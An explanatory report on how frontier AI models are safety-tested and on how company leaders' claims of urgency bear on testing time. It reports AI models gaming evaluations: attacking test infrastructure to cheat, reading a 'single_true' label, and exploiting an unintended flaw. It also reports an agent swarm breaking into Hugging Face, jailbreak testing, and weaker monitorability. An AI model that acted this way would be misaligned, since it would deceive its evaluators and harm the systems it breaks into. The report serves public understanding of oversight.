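# What AI company leaders say about urgency, and how it affects safety testing

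## What is tested before a frontier AI model is trained, used or released, and who decides?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them: OpenAI, where Sam Altman is chief executive and Greg Brockman president; Anthropic, under Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis; Meta, under Mark Zuckerberg; and xAI, Elon Musk's company. Some of these leaders say far more powerful systems are months or a few years off. They also run the companies that decide how long to test each new model before training it further, using it in-house or selling it. Safety testing, also called evaluation, means the checks a company makes before each of these steps for dangerous abilities, misbehaviour and weak safeguards.

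AI companies develop a model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and code. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Staff may then use the model inside the company to write code or run experiments, which is called internal deployment. Finally, the company releases the model to customers, sometimes to a few of them first. A bad test result can delay a model at any of these stages. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because OpenAI delayed it more than once and published a good deal about why.

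### The points at which a model can wait

Before pretraining there is no new model to test, so a company can only look at its last one and ask whether its security and training methods are good enough for something stronger. In November 2026, Amodei postponed pretraining of Anthropic's next model from that month to January. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, he wanted the time to work on security and on alignment, which is making a model behave as its developers intend.

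Astra's delays came later, during reinforcement learning. That summer, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of hacking skill. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI still stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it hardened their training environments, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Then, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability.

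A safety framework is a company's written policy on which test results call for which safeguards, and a capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a stop. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two such thresholds. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. Because safeguards can be required during development, a test on the unfinished Astra model had immediate consequences. OpenAI expanded its testing, slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also delayed one large training run, meant for later versions of Astra, until 28 August.

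OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict internal use of new models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model must pass a new "blocking" alignment evaluation before staff can use it, then go through a period of restricted use before it becomes widely available in-house as a coding agent. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that misuse and misbehaviour can also do harm inside a company, so testing only before public release comes too late for some of the risk. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to improve future models.

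By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to The Next Web (2026). A restriction meant to last longer applied only to advanced cybersecurity work, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reserves for a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders later. The release came 27 days after the warning of 7 August, though some of the testing was done before the warning.

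### What the tests look for

Some tests measure what a model could do if misused. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can give a novice meaningful help towards a known severe threat. Nobody wants to test that directly, so OpenAI relies largely on indirect tests, mostly questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. One set has 322 virology problems, and a model gets credit for a problem only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on it. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores, and Astra scored 55.78%. On a second set, with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63.33%, but it refused many of the questions, and its score rises to 90% if refusals count as correct. OpenAI uses this second, more cautious count. By that count Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated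 it as High.

The Critical level for biology covers models that could help an expert make something new. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests for this level. OpenAI concedes that the thresholds are hard to set, and three of them rest partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so scoring below them is weaker evidence than it sounds.

The cyber tests moved from known flaws to unknown ones. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 published vulnerabilities in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The score looked too good, and in one task Astra had failed to exploit the intended flaw and got in through a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Finally, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a real browser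 and a real operating system, both with strong protections, and it broke into both. The experts could supervise for safety but could not offer ideas, so this also tested Astra's autonomy.

An outside firm, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which involve real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and OpenAI's threshold depends on attacks against "many hardened real-world critical systems". Deciding whether a model has crossed such a threshold means judging uneven evidence, and here OpenAI chose the interpretation that required it to do more.

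Other tests measure AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to do the work of building better models. In one, Astra had to find the causes of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that had each taken up hours or days of experienced researchers' time. It scored 78.05%, and OpenAI judged that Astra was still below the High level.

Tests for misbehaviour instead examine what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat, which was to attack the infrastructure around the test. OpenAI reports that Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra's clean result is weaker evidence if the model could tell that it was being tested. OpenAI also measured monitorability, which is how well people and other systems can follow what a model is doing and why, for instance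 by reading its written reasoning. Astra did worse than Sol.

Testers also check the safeguards by writing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and counting how often they work. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. These figures are for the models alone. In the product, separate programs also screen conversations and block some of what the model fails to refuse, so testers have to attack the model and these programs together too.

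### Who tests, and what the public sees

Company teams do most of this work, and outside organisations, known as external evaluators, do some of it. For Astra, the external evaluators included Irregular; SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks; Gray Swan, which builds tools for attacking AI systems; and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

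What an external evaluator can find out depends on what the company gives it. SecureBio ran its capability tests on a version of Astra without the usual refusals and with the protective filters off, which is the right way to learn what a model can do. UK AISI examined Astra's monitorability but could not complete the tests in which the model acts over many steps, and it reported that a "limited amount of testing time" had reduced the depth of its analysis. An embedded evaluator would have continuing access to staff, systems and records, close to that of an employee. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

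The public learns the test results mainly from the system card, which some companies call a model card and which is usually published on the day of release. Astra's is long, in places unflattering, and includes the outside evaluators' findings and reservations, but it is still the company's own account. OpenAI keeps a fuller report on safeguards internal, partly because some details would help attackers.

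Twelve companies had also published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that many of the frameworks share elements such as conditions for halting development, an intention to test a model's full ability, and a schedule for testing. They differ a good deal in what they promise.

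### Where the time goes

Tests can be quick to run, and most of the calendar time goes to the work before and after them. Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours and into the operating system after less than 12, and many question sets take far less time.

People have to keep building new test tasks, because models learn from published material and become too capable for old tests. For Astra, OpenAI brought in three new biology tests based on unpublished laboratory data, and it had begun work on replacements before it started testing the model. Some old tests also turn out to have flaws. In one that OpenAI has now retired, the model had to say which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Some versions of the model worked out from a label in the test software containing "single_true" that exactly one would. OpenAI found this by reading transcripts,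 which is slow, and a score alone would never give testers a reason to do it.

Testers next try to draw out a model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. A model can look weak because it has the wrong tools, has too little time or refuses tasks. So they vary the prompts and software, and may need a version trained to help with any request. They have no obvious point at which to stop, and OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do.

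Expert trials depend on when experts are available. The human baseline scores for the biology tests came from 36 virologists in one case, 19 scientists with doctorates in another and 12 in a third. A company can reuse a baseline for its next model, so it mostly has to recruit experts for the first model, and then again when the test becomes too easy.

Fixing the faults found in testing was probably the slowest part for Astra. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. On 18 August, it reported that a significant number were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

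A fix then has to be retested. After Astra's 29-hour success against the browser, OpenAI's experts noticed that the copy under attack lacked some of the protections in the official version. They sent the model back, and it needed another 12 hours. Safeguards also need retesting after a fix, but that retest comes at the very end, when there may be no time left for it. In April 2026 OpenAI said it had repaired a weakness in the safeguards of an earlier model, GPT-5.5. UK AISI was unable to check the final version properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement.

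The last step is the write-up. OpenAI published Astra's system card on launch day and amended it on 9, 22 and 29 September. The changes included corrected scores on a health test that OpenAI had set up wrongly, and a fuller statement of the limits of its alignment tests. Many of these steps can overlap, so adding up their lengths can overstate the total time, but repair and retesting must each wait for the previous step.

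### Who can stop a launch

At OpenAI, the evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own safety leaders, which can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership makes the final decision, as it did for Astra. External evaluators can report problems and complain of too little time, but they have no vote. Amodei writes in his November essay that the risk of losing control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Holding a model back is still mostly voluntary. The American state laws that Amodei lists in *Policy on the AI Exponential* are about disclosing safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. He proposes giving the government the power to block a release based on an outside assessment.

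## What have company leaders said about how soon powerful AI will come, and do measurements bear them out?

The company leaders who can hold a model back have also said publicly how soon they expect AI to become far more powerful. A stated timeline is a claim about when AI will reach a named ability or danger. Leaders gave many stated timelines in 2026, but these are hard to compare because one leader may mean an AI that outperforms Nobel laureates and another an AI that can build its own successor.

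### What the leaders expect, and when

Amodei has written the most on this question. By "powerful AI" he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in so many copies that he also calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it could be as little as one or two years away, but could also take much longer. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called it likely if AI's scaling laws, which predict how general ability rises with computing power, continue for "only a year or two longer". The June forecast is conditional and its period starts five months later, but it doesn't contradict the January one, because both periods include the second half of 2027. Still, a forecast of "a year or two" is hard to prove wrong if its author renews it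 every few months.

In September, Amodei (2026) claimed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the agent swarm that broke into Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller). He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. His claim assumes a swarm as badly aligned as the one in the summer, so it is weaker than a prediction that the attack will happen. He also wished for "an extra year or two" for alignment research to advance before models reach critical levels of ability. By November, Amodei was writing that "everything is happening faster" and that AI was overtaking people in one field after another.

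The process behind this worry is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help build the next. It is "full" when no human takes part. In TechRadar's *You would be able to say to it*, an Anthropic co-founder says a person could tell such a system to "make a better version of yourself" and it would do so alone. In May, Jack Clark, also a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a more than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Decoder reported in the same month that he gave about 30% for 2027. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, describes full self-improvement as neither here yet nor inevitable, but possible sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

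OpenAI mostly announces targets. In September, it said in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached the first, an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for a lot of human help, and Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. The next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which OpenAI wants to "further progress on deep learning and alignment", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

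Amodei's September essay links to *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as a sign that self-improvement is starting across the industry. In a post written after *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki warned that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027", according to the Free Press Journal. He bases this on what happened in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and after one upgrade they began to answer long-standing questions one after another. Simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, so he thinks a capable enough model might find many of them at once. He is arguing by analogy, and advances in pretraining could come much more slowly than the mathematical results did, because a new training method has to be tried out on expensive computers, whereas a proof can be checked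 on paper.

The other leaders' views differ widely. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Musk said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026 and would be by the end of 2027. At the same meeting, Hassabis gave a 50% chance that AI would have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. Zuckerberg has said agents were advancing more slowly than he had expected.

| Leader and date (2026) | What would happen | When |
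|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January | Powerful AI could arrive | As little as one or two years, possibly much longer |
| Amodei, June | Powerful AI is likely, if scaling laws hold | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
| Amodei, September | A misaligned swarm could take over the internet | March to September 2027 |
| Clark, May | A model fully trains its successor | About 30% by 2027, over 60% by the end of 2028 |
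| OpenAI, September | An automated research intern | Already reached, by its own measurements |
| OpenAI, September | An automated AI researcher (a target) | March 2028 |
| Pachocki, late in the year | An avalanche of advances in pretraining | "As soon as 2027" |
| Musk, January | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026 or 2027 |
| Hassabis, January | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 50% by the end of the decade |
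| Zuckerberg | Agents advance more slowly than he expected | No date |

Only Clark and Hassabis gave probabilities, which other people can score later. A claim that something "could" happen survives almost any outcome.

### What the urgency is supposed to justify

A leader can use the claim that time is short to argue for building quickly, being afraid, or passing laws soon. Amodei makes all three arguments, sometimes within a page.

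He opens his September essay with the case for building AI quickly. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, more people will die with every year of delay. In November he adds a second reason, that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His fears about AI come from the Hugging Face swarm and from self-improvement that could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems.

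The case for early rules depends on how slowly legislatures act. In June, Amodei compared lawmakers to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses" in that time. He judged the first policy moves to be at least a year behind the technology. Anthropic was planning to raise AI self-improvement with lawmakers, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

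These views are compatible, but the numbers leave little room for a slowdown. Amodei also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. He would like an extra year or two, which would use up the whole lead and probably more if only American companies slowed down. That is the outcome he warns against in his argument about authoritarian states. He needs China to slow down too, or to have trouble keeping up, so his plan includes both talks with China and continued limits on chip exports. Someone who doubts that either will work can accept everything he says about the danger and still reject the slowdown.

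Pachocki similarly expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but thinks this help is unlikely to keep up with the full acceleration possible in pretraining. He therefore proposes that companies agree on shared limits.

News reports have sometimes oversimplified Anthropic's position. In the passage of the June post that Scientific American quotes, Anthropic asks only that the world be able to slow or temporarily halt development if it needs to. Fortune (2026) described the post as urging an industry-wide pause. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". A company can want the option of a pause and still oppose one now, but a reader who saw only the headlines could easily think Anthropic had changed its position.

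### The evidence Anthropic offered in June

*When AI builds itself* starts with the length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long each task takes a skilled person. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours. Anthropic estimates that this length now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. If the trend holds, it expects models to complete tasks of several days in 2026 and of weeks in 2027.

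The arithmetic behind the forecast of week-long tasks is right, since three doublings a year turn 12 hours in early 2026 into 96 hours in early 2027, a little over two working weeks. But these figures come from METR's tests and give the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time, so Anthropic's phrase "reliably complete" is too strong. Nobody can yet check the forecast with those tests, because they can't measure tasks much longer than 16 hours, and METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed "at least" that length.

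Anthropic added internal figures. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In one regular test, a model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

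In a more ambitious trial, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the performance of the weak supervisor and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-size models.

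Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and had a separate Claude judge whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. The test is useful mainly for comparing one model with the next. It doesn't measure how Claude compares with researchers in general, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

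These results make it plausible that AI is doing a large part of the work, but they do not measure how much faster the company's models are improving. Anthropic concedes that its engineers' eightfold increase in merged code almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity, and an engineer who writes code in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run. Measuring the pace of the whole company requires looking at the models it produces.

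### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on models, computing, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

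The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time and found that they rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's other description of this result, that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

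The timeline includes models that Anthropic has not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR dated each of these from the day most employees could use it. Three of them finished training between July and October, and they strongly affect the result. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than the speed-up of 1.7 in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card because it includes newer models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could still have seen a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. Outsiders could therefore barely see the acceleration that the leaders were talking about.

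The 1.9 estimate is less precise than it looks. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offered two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

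METR lists further errors in both directions. The index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. In the other direction, some growth rates rose again recently, and the index has at times understated growth in real-world effects.

The cause of the speed-up is harder to determine than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used for training) does not explain it. The team guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said they used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls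 on Slack, the company's messaging system, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave the answers very little weight.

METR also looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration over the next 12 months and found no significant ones. It had little confidence in this finding, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it learned more.

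A reader cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could report where redactions mattered but could not show what they removed, and its team never got to use the unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If the details really would speed up rivals, publishing them would add to the danger METR is warning about. But a company would give the same defence if it only wanted to protect valuable trade secrets, and an outsider cannot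 tell how much of the material was redacted for each reason.

### Does this contradict Anthropic's own finding?

Anthropic had been more cautious. In its August public risk report, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and in September it again found no sustained twofold speed-up that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz recalls that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. METR put it at a factor of two a few weeks later.

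METR's headline figure includes every cause of the speed-up, while Anthropic's finding covers only the part attributable to AI. If Anthropic's pace went from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone took it from 1 to 1.8. On this reading, METR's central figures still fall slightly short of a doubling due to AI, although they are far too uncertain to distinguish 1.8 from 2.

The comparison periods differ too. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises this as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with the change plausibly caused by AI. METR compared the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slow. If it was, doubling its rate is a lower bar than doubling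 the fastest rate. The policy also refers to overall ability, while METR's evidence is strongest for well-specified tasks.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That view is reasonable if the policy requires a doubling to come mostly from AI. A stricter reader could require AI to account for the whole doubling and conclude that Anthropic is just short of the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

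The August report's wording looks like a bigger problem than the difference in definitions. In a private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. Using figures from that version, METR calculated 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", according to Brinsa. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had made related criticisms of the previous report in May, finding that a staff survey provided little evidence about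 the overall risk and that Anthropic had missed the possibility of a large speed-up before AI fully automates research.

Cotra also estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. Suppose growth in computing and better methods each supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress. If total progress doubles while computing grows as before, methods must be improving three times as fast. If computing's share was somewhat smaller, the answer is nearer 2.5, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for the uncertainty. But researchers also need computing to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computing for experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. The easy ideas also run out faster, so she raises her estimate to perhaps ten times as much labour.

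This is close to the employees' estimate of 12, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. I would be less impressed by it than she is, because

 the employees' figure comes from a casual poll and her own could easily have come out at 5 or 20. Her further extrapolation, in which the speed-up feeds on itself and produces superintelligence within a year, also needs the acceleration to keep compounding. METR saw no obstacle to that, with the low confidence already described.

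### The rest of the industry, and the forecasters

Measurements of the whole field, not just Anthropic, suggest steadier progress. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since then, Epoch's index has risen steadily. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress therefore seems to have sped up once, around 2024, and then continued at the new pace.

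This is compatible with a recent acceleration inside Anthropic, because Epoch's index tracks public models and METR's result depends heavily on unreleased ones. If METR is right, Epoch's index should rise faster as those models or their successors are released. If the index instead keeps to its current trend through 2027, METR's lower estimates will look more plausible.

Pachocki reports that OpenAI's progress in pretraining accelerated steeply in 2026, but the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. Two leading companies therefore report faster progress, but AI may have contributed much less to it at one than at the other.

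Professional forecasters expect a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives median dates for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100. To qualify, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Clark's forecast requires AI to master only one line of work, building AI, so the different definitions explain some of the twenty-year gap. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because an AI that could build ever better successors would probably not need two decades to learn the other occupations.

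The institute surveyed its experts in April and May, before the Hugging Face break-in and METR's report. It has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The forecasters' late dates are therefore weak evidence against the leaders' predictions, but they show that many informed people who looked at the public record in early 2026 did not expect anything like Clark's timetable.

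### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Critics suspect the warnings are a form of advertising. A company that says its product may soon be powerful enough to build its own successor is also telling investors that the product is very valuable. Fortune pointed out that Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, published its June warning as it prepared to go public. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. METR's report, which Anthropic had invited, came out two weeks before the listing.

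Amodei writes that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when this led to accusations of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", the last of which means shaping rules to suit the company that lobbies for them. He says he warns about lost jobs so that governments and businesses can prepare. He also claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. This is his own account, and he has good reason to describe the company favorably.

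The August report is better evidence because Anthropic chose its wording when a larger number would have helped its advertising. It told the public "not yet by a factor of 2" while privately considering a higher figure plausible. This counts against the theory that the company exaggerates its progress whenever it can. But Anthropic also had an interest in reporting a lower number, which kept it below its own threshold.

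METR's work is also useful because METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although it depends on them for access and free use of their models. Its central conclusion supports Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up AI development, but not his estimate that a swarm that could take over the internet is 6 to 12 months away. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and using that to date a particular catastrophe requires several more assumptions.

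Company leaders can profit from a claim and still believe it. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw in the June post "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". Share prices don't establish leaders' motives either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model, but a single day's price cannot show whether investors liked the delay, the rest of the essay or something else.

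People who reject the warnings have interests too. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposed it. Nvidia earns most of its revenue from chips for AI data centres, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

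## How can a belief that time is short change the time given to testing?

A leader who sincerely expects far more powerful AI within a year or two has a reason to test the next model quickly, because a lost month would be hard to make up. The same belief is also a reason to check the model more carefully, since it may be the one that does real damage.

### How urgency can shorten testing

A launch date set in advance can shorten testing even if nobody decides to test less. If a company plans 16 weeks of training and four weeks of testing, promises its customers a date, and then finishes training two weeks late, the testers lose half their time unless the date moves. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described a tight schedule for Claude 4 in 2025, saying in NBC Los Angeles' *Amazon-backed Anthropic debuts its most powerful AI model yet* that new training infrastructure had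 made the work "very down-to-the-wire for the teams". He was talking about getting the systems to run and did not say that anyone had cut a test, but such a schedule leaves little time to fix a problem that testers find late.

Leaders also fear losing a lead. 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, explains that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers. Even if all the companies agreed that a slowdown would be safer, none would want to go first. Kaplan gave a similar reason when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, telling Time that such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026). Short timelines make this fear worse. A company that expects ten more years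 of competition can lose a few months and catch up later, but one that expects the outcome to be settled next year may see no chance to recover.

Delaying in-house use of a new model for testing can now slow a company's research, which hardly happened when models could not help with it. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, write that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI says its agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If testing keeps a new model from those researchers for a week, the company loses a week of its help. Staff may also resist losing access to a model. Kaplan recalled that when Anthropic wanted the people trying out Claude 4 to switch back to older models, so that developers could keep improving the new ones, nobody wanted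 to.

Faster research also brings the next model sooner. Four weeks of testing take up 15% of the time between models if they arrive every 26 weeks, and 31% if they arrive every 13. Anthropic acknowledges in its share sale prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Finally, testing needs skilled people who could be building models instead. Fist and Khan worry that competition will push companies to invest in capabilities at the expense of monitoring and control. The clearest recent move was in the opposite direction. In November 2026, Anthropic reassigned more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. That is about 2% of the roughly 5,300 people it employed at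 the end of September, though a larger share of its technical staff. Anthropic had good reason to announce this transfer, while a company that moved testers to capabilities work would probably keep quiet about it.

### What Anthropic told its investors about new models

Revenue is another reason to launch quickly. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic attributes customer usage, and therefore revenue, to new models, and describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). In 2025, most of Anthropic's revenue already came from other companies that built its models into their own products (Big Technology, 2025, *The Making Of Dario Amodei*), and such customers have a reason to switch when a rival's model is better.

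Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investor site. If that growth had come six weeks later, third-quarter revenue would have been roughly $2.5 billion to $3 billion lower. Delaying a single model by six weeks would probably cost less than that, because revenue also grows when new customers start using existing models.

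Anthropic has large bills to pay whether or not a model is late. Its contractual obligations came to $895.4 billion in the amended prospectus of 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The payments are spread over many years, but Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing fast. It could still afford a delay of several weeks, because it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and the share sale has since added to that. The financial pressure comes from what investors expect over the next few years.

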